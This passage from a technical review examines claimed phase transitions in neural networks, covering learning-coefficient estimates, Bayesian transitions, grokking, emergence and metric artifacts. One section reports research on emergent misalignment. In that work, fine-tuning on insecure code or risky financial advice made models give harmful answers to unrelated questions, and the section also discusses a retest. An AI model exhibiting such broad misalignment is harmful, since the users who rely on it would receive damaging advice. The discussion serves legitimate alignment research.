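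With no weight decay and s = 1, the two-weight network has λ = 1/2. Its minima form the curve uv = 1, and the loss rises only across the curve. If s = 0, the loss is ½u²v², and its minima form two lines that cross at the origin. At the crossing, λ is still 1/2, but m is 2.

### The free energy formula

In Bayesian learning, every set of weights has a probability, called the posterior, which is proportional to a prior probability times e^(−nL(w)). Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to an example. Most of the posterior around w* comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The total probability of the region is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL(w*)) n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is

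F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n + constant.

This is Watanabe's free energy formula, leaving out a smaller log log n term that appears when m is above 1. The region with the lowest F has the highest posterior probability.

Suppose region A is simpler and region B fits better. If A's loss is higher by ΔL and B's coefficient is higher by Δλ, then, ignoring the constants,

F_B − F_A = Δλ log n − nΔL.

With few examples, the first term can be larger, so A has more probability. But n grows faster than log n, so B eventually has more. The switch occurs when n/log n = Δλ/ΔL. This is a Bayesian phase transition, where most of the posterior moves from one region to another as n grows.

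### What role this leaves for λ

The control parameter in this transition is n, and the phase is the region that the posterior occupies. The coefficient is a property of each region. It helps determine the value of n at which the posterior switches regions, but that doesn't make it an order parameter.

The closest counterparts of the local learning coefficient in physics are entropy and heat capacity. Free energy is E − TS, where T is the temperature and S is the entropy. Dividing Watanabe's formula by n gives L + (λ log n)/n, so if 1/n corresponds to T, the entropy is −λ log n, which is the logarithm of the volume available to the network.

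At low temperature T, the average loss is λT above the minimum, so λ is also the network's heat capacity, the rate at which its average loss rises with T. Each direction in which the loss is quadratic contributes 1/2 to λ, as each quadratic term in the energy of a classical gas does to the gas's heat capacity.

Ice and water differ in entropy and heat capacity, but neither quantity is zero in one of the phases, and neither describes how the arrangement of the molecules changes.

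Two phases can also have the same λ. If weight decay is counted as part of the loss in the two-weight network, the minimum is quadratic in both directions on either side of the transition at γ = s, so λ = 1 in both phases. At the transition, one direction becomes quartic and λ falls to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The weight w distinguishes the two phases, while λ only identifies the critical point.

### Polygons in the superposition model

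*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough that some of the coefficients can be derived exactly. The network is the superposition model with six features and two hidden dimensions, in the limit where only one feature is active at a time. Each feature is an arrow in a plane. In the solutions the paper calls k-gons, k arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular polygon, and the network represents only those k features.

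| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each coefficient here is half the number of directions that raise the loss. The network has 18 parameters, 12 for the arrows and six biases, so λ would be 9 if every direction raised it. Rotating the 6-gon leaves the loss unchanged, so only 17 directions raise it and λ is 17/2. The 5-gon has three more free directions, because the unused feature's bias can take any negative value and its arrow can move in both dimensions as long as it stays short. That leaves 14 directions, so λ is 7. In the 5⁺-gon, those three directions are no longer free, because the unused feature has a positive bias that must be exactly 1/12 and an arrow of length zero.

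The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same λ, so distinguishing them requires another quantity, such as the length of the shortest arrow. This length is at most 0.53 in the 5-gon, zero in the 5⁺-gon and 1.32 in the 6-gon. It also reflects a broken symmetry, because all six features are equivalent in the data but the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon leave one of them out.

To look for the transition, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different values of n, using ten random datasets for each. They classified every sample by the number of corners in its polygon. The formula gives a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at n = 601, and in the samples it occurred between n = 600 and n = 700. The classification was unreliable below about n = 400.

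### How firm the prediction is

The leading terms alone put the switch at n ≈ 445, where n/log n equals Δλ/ΔL = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73. The rest of the predicted value comes from the constants. Chen and colleagues used a normal prior, which makes large weights less probable, and the 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases than the 5-gon. The prior therefore adds 2.75 to the difference in free energy and moves the switch to n = 601.

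Changing the constant by one unit moves the switch by about 55 examples. They include only the prior's contribution and acknowledge that the other constants are not well understood. One constant they leave out depends on the curvature of the loss around each solution and could plausibly be a few units.

A factor of one half matters more. The formula needs the negative log-probability, which for their model is half the squared error. The losses in the table are full squared errors. Using half of each value more than doubles the critical n:

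| Loss used in the formula | Leading terms only | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

According to the paper, the samples came from the probability model that includes the factor of one half on the squared error. If the code did this, the sampled switch came at about half the predicted n. The predicted and sampled switch points agree closely only if the sampler used the full squared error. In either case, the samples support the basic claim that the more accurate solution replaces the simpler one as n grows.

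The change is also gradual. With the values that give 601, the 6-gon's probability relative to the 5-gon rises from 10% to 90% between about 480 and 720 examples. Increasing n can't make the change sharper, because n is the control parameter and more examples move the network past the transition.

A large-system limit would require Δλ to grow. If Δλ were 100 times as large and ΔL stayed the same, the leading terms would put the switch near n = 83,000, and the 10–90% range would be only 0.3% of that n. Networks with more features might behave this way, but the experiments on the posterior cover only networks with four, five and six features.

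### Transitions in the posterior and in training

Chen and colleagues use "dynamical transition" to mean a move from one loss plateau to another during training. They started one set of runs, with 30 random seeds, close to a 4-gon and trained on 1,000 examples. Most of these runs had no transition. In the rest, the estimated λ jumped as the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". They also started 400 runs from posterior samples taken at n = 100. The plateaus in both sets of runs matched the known polygon solutions.

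They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition in training corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two regions. A Bayesian transition need not have a matching dynamical one. Training moved from 4-gons to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon, but they never saw it move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though that is the clearest switch in the posterior. A barrier or a large distance between two solutions can prevent training from moving between them even when the posterior shifts from one to the other.

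The hypothesis is weaker than it first appears because it mostly amounts to the claim that λ rises when training moves to a lower plateau. A transition in training lowers the loss, so if λ also rises, the free energy formula gives a crossing at some n unless the constants prevent it. Even the rise in λ was uncertain for two of the observed transitions, where the predicted n is so small that minor errors in λ or the constants could remove the crossing.

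The hypothesis also does not require the Bayesian transition to occur at the number of examples used in training. For the step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, the crossing predicted by the free energy formula is near n = 1,600. At n = 1,000, the 5-gon is about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon under the formula, yet training on 1,000 examples still moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. Using half the squared error would make the mismatch larger. Gradient descent reduced the loss, and the free energy formula did not determine its path.

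### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers use the heat capacity instead. They sample weights around w* with probability proportional to

exp[ −L(w)/T − (κ/2)‖w − w*‖² ],

where κ sets the strength of a pull towards w*. The estimate is the average extra loss divided by the temperature:

λ̂ = (⟨L⟩ − L(w*)) / T.

A common choice is T = (log n)/n, which is 0.0069 for 1,000 examples. The sampling method is Langevin dynamics, with the pull towards w* added to each step.

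The pull keeps the sampler near the solution, but it also changes the answer. For a bowl with loss kw², exact sampling gives

λ̂ = ½ / (1 + κT/(2k)).

If k is much larger than κT/2, the estimate is close to the correct value of 1/2. If k equals κT/2, the estimate is 1/4, which is the correct value for the flatter valley w⁴. If k is much smaller, the estimate is close to 0, as it would be for a completely flat direction.

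In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the estimator on models with known learning coefficients. For linear networks with 100 inputs and a hidden layer of width r, the true learning coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², so both terms were 13–14% too small.

The estimates were also too low for polynomials, where λ should be half the number of coefficients. This is probably because the estimator can't detect the higher powers. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the average square of x¹⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so its coefficient barely affects the loss. At the highest degrees, there were also more coefficients than training examples. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can agree on the restricted range of inputs, but two different polynomials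 can't agree on a whole interval.

The formula can give negative estimates, although λ is always positive. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at very flat 4-gons. Adjusting the sampler's step size for each solution fixed this, but nobody knows in advance which solution a training run will reach, so they kept one setting throughout. They argue that the estimates still rank the solutions correctly.

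A more serious problem arises when w* isn't a minimum. The plateau of the two-weight network lies near a saddle at u = v = 0, where the loss is ½ for s = 1. With T = 0.01 and κ = 1, the sampler moves from there to weights with almost no loss, and the formula gives about −50. Many plateaus in training lie near saddles, so λ itself is undefined at some of the points where researchers most want to measure it.

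Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured how much this matters for five networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. The first three rows below use the same average loss, but each subtracts a different reference value. The last row needs no reference value because it uses the variance of the loss divided by T², after removing the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches.

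| Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the current weights as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss along the sampled path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss sampled at the end of training | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Corrected variance | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the curve rises under two of the methods and falls under two others. The variance also fell without the noise correction, and batch noise accounted for 77.5% of it at epoch 40. Cai therefore treats the result as a measurement at one chosen scale, and equates it with λ only if the network is at a minimum and the temperature is low enough.

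In practice, even a low temperature may not give an accurate estimate of λ. For the loss u²v², λ is 1/2, but exact sampling at T = 0.0001 in Cai's set-up still gives about 0.43, because the estimate converges only logarithmically as T falls.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual justification for measuring λ during training, which is to treat the neighborhood of each saved set of weights as its own small Bayesian model. The estimate then describes the loss around the current weights, but it does not imply that the training run is a sample from the posterior.

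### Stages and single heads in transformers

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator to small language models and divided training into stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same stages for two-layer transformers without MLP layers. The models first learn bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), then longer common sequences, including some with gaps. They next form previous-token heads, then induction heads, and finally converge. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the estimated λ changes when such events occur.

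A coefficient for the whole network can't show which part changed. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced a refined version that varies only the weights of one attention head. The heads' coefficients were similar at the start of training and gradually separated. When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads using only the shape of each head's coefficient curve over training, the groups matched the heads' functions.

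At the end of training, second-layer heads with low coefficients mostly carried out simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with high coefficients had memorized more token sequences.

The difference between two heads' refined coefficients is a better candidate for an order parameter than λ itself, because it should be close to zero until the heads specialize and break the symmetry between them. However, the curves are still plotted against training time, and two heads with different functions could have equal coefficients.

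Measuring the loss on different data can distinguish such heads. Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that that head had specialized in patterns common in code. They disabled each head in turn and found that the same head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

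They acknowledge that the weights are unlikely to be at a minimum during training, and that nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. Like Chen and colleagues, they trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values.

### Grokking with a fixed training set

The coefficient can fall during training as well as rise. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs, on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined while validation accuracy climbed. Training accuracy had already leveled off by then. They conclude that the network moves from a complicated memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one with a similar training loss.

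The number of examples, n, is fixed during such a run, so this is not a Bayesian transition in n. The researchers make the same distinction. They use the theory to ask which solution the posterior favors, not when training will reach it.

Their account also conflicts with the antecedent hypothesis. If the generalizing solution has a lower coefficient than the memorizing one and no higher loss, its free energy is lower at every n to leading order, so the two free energies do not cross. A Bayesian counterpart would then have to come from the constants, or from a memorizing solution whose complexity depends on the size of the training set, as Varma and colleagues propose.

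Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ in networks with K hidden neurons. For a generalizing solution in which every neuron contributes something different,

λ = ½K(3p − 1).

Each neuron has 3p weights, 2p incoming and p outgoing. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so one combination of the weights doesn't matter. For a memorizing solution, the incoming weights are assumed to stay frozen at their random starting values. If K is above 2p − 1 and far below p², λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

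With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their main experiment, these formulas put the memorizing solution between about 2,800 and 27,100 and the generalizing one at about 80,900, which is the opposite of the order in their account. The two numbers are not really comparable, because only one includes the incoming weights.

The generalizing value would be lower if the network used fewer distinct neurons, which the paper allows for. It would fall below 27,100 only if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons. In the experiments, the final estimate grew in proportion to K, which is hard to reconcile with networks of every width sharing one compact solution. The case that λ falls during grokking therefore depends on the estimates rather than the formulas.

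Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The hypothesis has the form of the Arrhenius law, but with the difference in free energy between the memorizing and generalizing states in place of the barrier height. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the logarithm of the waiting time was only weakly related to the free energy difference.

In 60 runs of the superposition model, even the direction of the relationship depended on how the transitions were detected, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. A weak relationship is unsurprising because the depths of two valleys don't determine the height of the hill between them.

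### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy gives the probability of each action, and the policy's regret is the difference between the best possible average reward and its own. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, proved a version of the free energy formula in which regret replaces loss and n counts attempts at the task. The proof requires, roughly, that no attempt can beat the best possible result through luck.

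They then predicted that, in ordinary training, the regret would fall in sudden steps between plateaus and λ would rise at each step. To test this, they trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated λ (25 networks) | Standard deviation |
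|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimates of λ rose at the transitions, as predicted. But they also declined gradually within the third phase of every run, while the policy hardly changed. An order parameter for the policy should not drift like this. To identify the phases, the researchers instead measured the distance between the network's policy and the ideal policy for each phase. That distance is a better candidate because it depends on behavior and involves neither λ nor the regret.

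They also varied two proper control parameters between runs, the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and the discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count. With a discount rate of 0.99 and random placement in 60% or 70% of episodes, networks went straight from the first phase to the third. However, these results describe the path of training, and Elliott and colleagues note that the exact relationship between the posterior and gradient descent is still an open problem.

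### Has the coefficient predicted a transition?

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the evidence for the coefficient "largely retrospective". After training, researchers detect a change in λ and match it to a known event. The review adds that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happens.

Some of the results above are predictions, but not of when a training run will change. Elliott and colleagues predicted the direction in which λ would change, though Chen and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in a different model. Wang and colleagues predicted a head's specialty and confirmed it by disabling the head. Chen and colleagues calculated the position of a Bayesian transition from theory, subject to the doubt about the factor of one half.

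*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses the coefficient to intervene in training. When several algorithms reach the same loss on a task, the posterior favors the one with the lowest λ. The method aims to alter the training data so that the posterior favors a chosen algorithm. If this works reliably, it is non-retrospective evidence that λ influences which solution a network learns, but it does not forecast a transition in an unaltered run.

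Forecasting a transition is difficult partly because researchers can estimate a solution's λ only from weights that already implement it. The formula requires the loss and λ of both solutions, but a researcher watching a single run doesn't have weights for the second solution until after the transition. Researchers could use coefficients from earlier runs, but the formula would then give a critical number of examples for a settled network, not the training step at which gradient descent will switch solutions.

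## Searching for order parameters in language models

For a soft committee machine, theorists could derive the order parameter because they knew the teacher network and the symmetry. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so researchers look for candidate order parameters in the text it writes or in its internal activity. Before trusting any sudden change they find, they have to check that it isn't an artifact of how they scored the model.

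### How a metric can create a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric.

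Suppose a model gets credit for an answer only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p and the errors are independent, a ten-token answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

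The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then climbs. A small test set exaggerates the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, even though its true accuracy is above zero.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. The accuracy on answers of k tokens is then

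exp[ −k (c/N)^a ],

where c and a are constants. Longer answers move this curve to larger models, but they don't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. If a = ½, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% as N grows about 480-fold, whatever the length of the answer. Making the answer ten times as long moves the whole curve to models 100 times as large. Answer length therefore does not act as a large-system limit.

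Widely spaced model sizes can make even such a slow climb look abrupt. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* rescored the same model answers to arithmetic problems with different metrics. As model size increased, accuracy appeared to jump, but the number of tokens that would need correcting fell smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

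Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced a jump in the measured performance of small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The networks improved smoothly with size when scored by average error, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff. They conclude that some previously claimed emergent abilities were artifacts of the scoring, but state explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities.

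### What survives a change of metric

A discontinuity remains under any smooth, reversible change of metric. For example, p¹⁰ and log p jump wherever p jumps and change smoothly wherever p does. Rescaling can only change the shape of the curve, as in the two-weight network, where w grows as a square root and w² grows linearly. A cutoff is neither smooth nor reversible, so it can create a jump or hide one.

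According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists said that the metric argument does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed reply. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same collection of text, and plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

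The exam results did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. However, a model that confidently picks one of four options at random averages 1.5, and it can improve to 0.75 without knowing more answers, just by becoming less confident and giving each option a probability of ¼. Du and colleagues found that the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the 2.2 threshold.

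This is good evidence that the metric does not fully explain the results on these exams, but it does not establish a phase transition. Training loss is an outcome of training, not a setting that an experimenter holds fixed. Scores also rose gradually as loss fell below 2.2, so any transition would have to be continuous. A kink is hard to distinguish from a smooth bend when the saved versions of the model are about 43 billion tokens apart.

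The comparison of sizes suggests a crossover. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve of score against loss. If parameter count corresponds to system size, a true transition should look sharper in the larger models. Du and colleagues were not testing for this, and their points may be too far apart to reveal a modest difference in steepness.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) focuses on what a metric means relative to a baseline for the task, rather than on whether the metric is continuous. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) considers whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer metric should still count as emergent. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whether these abilities appear suddenly is still contested.

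### Comparing whole distributions of text

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a task metric. They vary a setting, let the model write at each value, and measure how much the probabilities of its possible outputs change. For a candidate transition point, they average the probabilities over a few settings on the left and a few on the right, then calculate

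D = ½ Σ (P_left − P_right)² / (P_left + P_right),

where the sum is over all possible texts. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. For example, if a model answers "True" with probability 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, and "False" otherwise, D is 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, D is 0.01. A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, so a sample of texts is enough to estimate D.

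A peak in D shows where the output changes fastest. For two settings a small distance δ apart, D is approximately Fδ²/4, where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a distribution depends on a setting. In a magnet, the Fisher information for the external field is proportional to the susceptibility. The method therefore finds the counterpart of a susceptibility peak, but describing what differs between the two sides of the peak still requires an order parameter.

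The length of the text is a natural system size. Even without a transition, F grows in proportion to length, because each extra token adds information. At a transition, the peak in F should grow faster than length. Arnold and colleagues did not test this, because they generated ten tokens at a time. They list output length among the variables that need further study.

The first experiment varied a number T in a prompt that asked whether T is larger than 42. Two models tuned to follow instructions showed a clear peak at 42, while the untuned models showed none. This is a useful test of whether a model can compare numbers, but any program that follows the rule would also change its answer at 42.

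When the prompt was only a number, D peaked between 2020 and 2021 for the Pythia models, a family of open language models. This is probably because their tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two for numbers from 2021 upward. D can detect such a change but can't distinguish it from a more interesting one.

The sampling temperature T is closer to a physicist's control parameter. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and chooses it with probability proportional to e^(z/T). In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, D peaked near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5 for one prompt. Arnold and colleagues describe three regimes: almost fixed output, sensible output and random output. They found a similar change at the higher temperature in a much simpler model that picks words by overall frequency, regardless of the surrounding words.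 Because this change doesn't require interaction between words, they consider it "better described as a crossover".

Xingyu Guo (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, proposes an order parameter for the same experiment, the average of the vectors that represent the generated tokens, which play the role of spins along a line. Guo reports that this average changes rapidly and the corresponding susceptibility peaks sharply near a particular temperature. The frequency-only model would be a useful control here too.

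Arnold and colleagues also compared versions of Pythia saved every 1,000 steps during training. When they compared neighboring versions on short prompts, D peaked near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. Each peak came from a single unusual version, after which the output returned almost to its previous behavior, so the peaks do not separate two phases. Averaging six versions on each side of the comparison suppressed most of this effect, because one outlier then contributes only a sixth of its side's average.

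### Questions in plain English

Arnold and Niels Lörch added order parameters to this method in a 2025 paper, *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*. Each order parameter is a plain-English question about a model's answer, such as whether it is harmful or wordy, and another language model scores the answer.

The distance D can be used to calculate how much of a change each question captures. A score based only on the text can't separate two settings better than the text itself can, so D for the scores is never larger than D for the full texts. Dividing D for the scores by D for the texts therefore gives a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose D is 0.50 for the texts, and the share of harmful answers rises from 5% to 40%. D for the harmfulness scores is then about 0.18, so harmfulness captures about 35% of the change.

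The shares for different questions don't have to add up to 100%. If harmful answers tend to be short, a question about length will capture some of the same change. A large share doesn't show that the change is sharp, because the calculation works equally well for two distant points on a smooth curve.

Arnold and Lörch applied the method to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. They studied a case in which fine-tuning on harmful examples makes a model broadly misaligned. The model's behavior changed later in training than the peak in gradient size, which other researchers had used as one sign of a phase transition.

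### A claimed transition and its retest

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a simpler setting and reported a sharp transition during fine-tuning.

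They used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two trainable vectors, A and B. With so few numbers to train, it is possible to follow the direction in which the adapter moves. If v(t) is one of these vectors at step t, the local cosine similarity is

the cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

This value is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns through a right angle, and +1 if it reverses. A spike marks a sudden turn, which Turner and colleagues linked to the start of misaligned behavior.

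The local cosine similarity can locate a turn in the training path, but it isn't an order parameter. The path can be equally straight before and after the turn, so the similarity doesn't distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one. Noise can also look like a turn, because two random movements in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The researchers who repeated the measurement ignored very small movements to limit this problem.

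Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report the retest in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs used risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. They used both a rank-1 adapter and a larger one.

At intervals during training, every model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

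The share of misaligned answers is a more natural order parameter than a bend in the path, but it counts only answers with alignment scores below 30, and this cutoff can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose all answers are coherent and their alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. As the average score falls from 80 to 60, 45 and 30, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.04% to 2%, 16% and 50%. Plotting the average score as well would show how much of a jump comes from the cutoff.

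Rao and colleagues found that training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could make a realigned model misaligned again.

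The internal signs were also unreliable. The local cosine similarity spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase but not in the later phases. It rose and fell repeatedly throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient had one spike near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious.

They report that the spike in cosine similarity did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment scores come from the larger one. The absence of a spike in the second risky phase is more informative, because the same measurement should detect a second transition if a spike is a reliable sign of one.

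Emergent misalignment itself still occurred in the retest, where narrow training on risky advice caused harmful answers to unrelated questions. The length problem affects the evidence on realignment, but Turner and colleagues' claim is about the first move into misalignment, which may still have been abrupt in their runs. However, the turn in the adapter was not a general marker of that move, at least in the one base model that Rao and colleagues tested.

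Neither study maps phases in the physicist's sense. Switching from risky to safe answers resembles a test for hysteresis, but it replaces the whole dataset at once and gives each stage of training a fixed number of steps. A better control parameter would be the share of risky answers in a mixed dataset. An experimenter could fix this share at each of several values and train from both aligned and misaligned starting points, as in the two-sided test proposed above for grokking.

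### Word counts in a small transformer

A search can also begin with pretraining. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* examines text generated by a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The researchers trained it from five random starting points for 600 epochs. They divided its output into 21-word windows and counted how many words in each window also appeared in the training text.

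Their main order parameter is the index of dispersion, the variance of this count divided by its average. It is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. For real words, the index began near 1, returned to about 1 around epochs 230–250, and then settled below 1. For non-words, it began below 1 and rose toward 1. The researchers interpret this exchange as a change from random to regular word use.

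Most of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Each window has 21 words, so if each word is independently real with probability p, the number of real words follows a binomial distribution with mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the mean gives an index of 1 − p for real words, and the same calculation gives p for non-words.

| Share of real words | Index for real words | Index for non-words |
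|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two values therefore swap places as the model learns to spell, even if the words are in random order. In this case, the index of dispersion adds no information beyond the share of real words.

The study's second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the full distribution of counts with a Poisson distribution. It should rise for real words and fall for non-words for the same reason, because a binomial distribution resembles a Poisson distribution only when p is small. If so, the agreement between the two measures is much weaker evidence for a transition than the researchers suggest. The binomial formula does not explain why the divergence for real words peaked while their index was close to 1. Comparing each window with a binomial distribution would show whether any unusual pattern remains.

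Two other changes do not depend on the Poisson comparison. The average length of real words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different non-words peaked near epoch 250 before it fell. The researchers compare this peak to crossing a barrier in a first-order transition. But a model that first repeats a few fragments can produce more kinds of error because its output becomes more varied before it becomes accurate.

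All five runs used the same model size and text, and only training time varied. They show that the timing is repeatable, but not that the change would become sharper in a larger model. The researchers leave finite-size scaling to future work.

### A phase diagram with two coordinates

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, look inside the model instead. As a transformer reads a document, each layer represents every token as a vector. At each layer, they describe the cloud of vectors for one document with two numbers:

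u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d = (tr C)² / tr C².

Here δ is this document's average vector minus the average vector of the other documents. The matrix C describes how the vectors vary within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The number u is large when the document is easy to tell apart from others, and d is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary.

As a document passes through the layers, its two numbers trace a path across a plane. Song and colleagues measured these paths in eight trained models and 156 networks with random weights in their transformer layers. The trained models' paths ended in a small central region, while most of the random networks' paths drifted toward the edges. The researchers call the central region the working phase and the surrounding region the drifting phase. They weighted the two groups equally and drew the boundary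 where points from trained and random networks are equally common.

They then followed one training run of Pythia-1.4B using 19 saved versions of the model. Their candidate order parameter is the share of points from the second half of the layers that lie in the working region. This share was almost zero at step 256, but at step 512 the vast majority of these points were in the region.

A network is likely to cross a boundary between trained and untrained networks at some point during training, so the crossing is not strong evidence of a transition. The share of points in the working region also fails to distinguish the initial state from the final one, since 89% of the points were already there at step 0, before any training. Song and colleagues still assign the step 0 model to the drifting phase because its path keeps moving in nearly the same direction from layer to layer and only happens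 to be passing through the region.

They therefore also measure how the path moves. The inertia coefficient α is the part of each layer's movement that carries over to the next layer. It fell from roughly 0.5 to about 0 between steps 256 and 512. α does separate step 0 from the trained model, so it is a better candidate order parameter than position alone.

The measurements fit a formula that mixes two values of α, one for each phase, weighted by the share of points in the working region. But only three model versions fall between step 0 and the jump, and 15 come after it. With two adjustable values for two groups of measurements, the formula would fit almost any quantity that changed in the same interval.

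The contraction rate shows whether neighboring paths move closer together from layer to layer. It is about zero in the drifting phase and positive in the working phase. Song and colleagues use its sign to distinguish the phases, but the rate changed without a jump.

### What the saved versions can show

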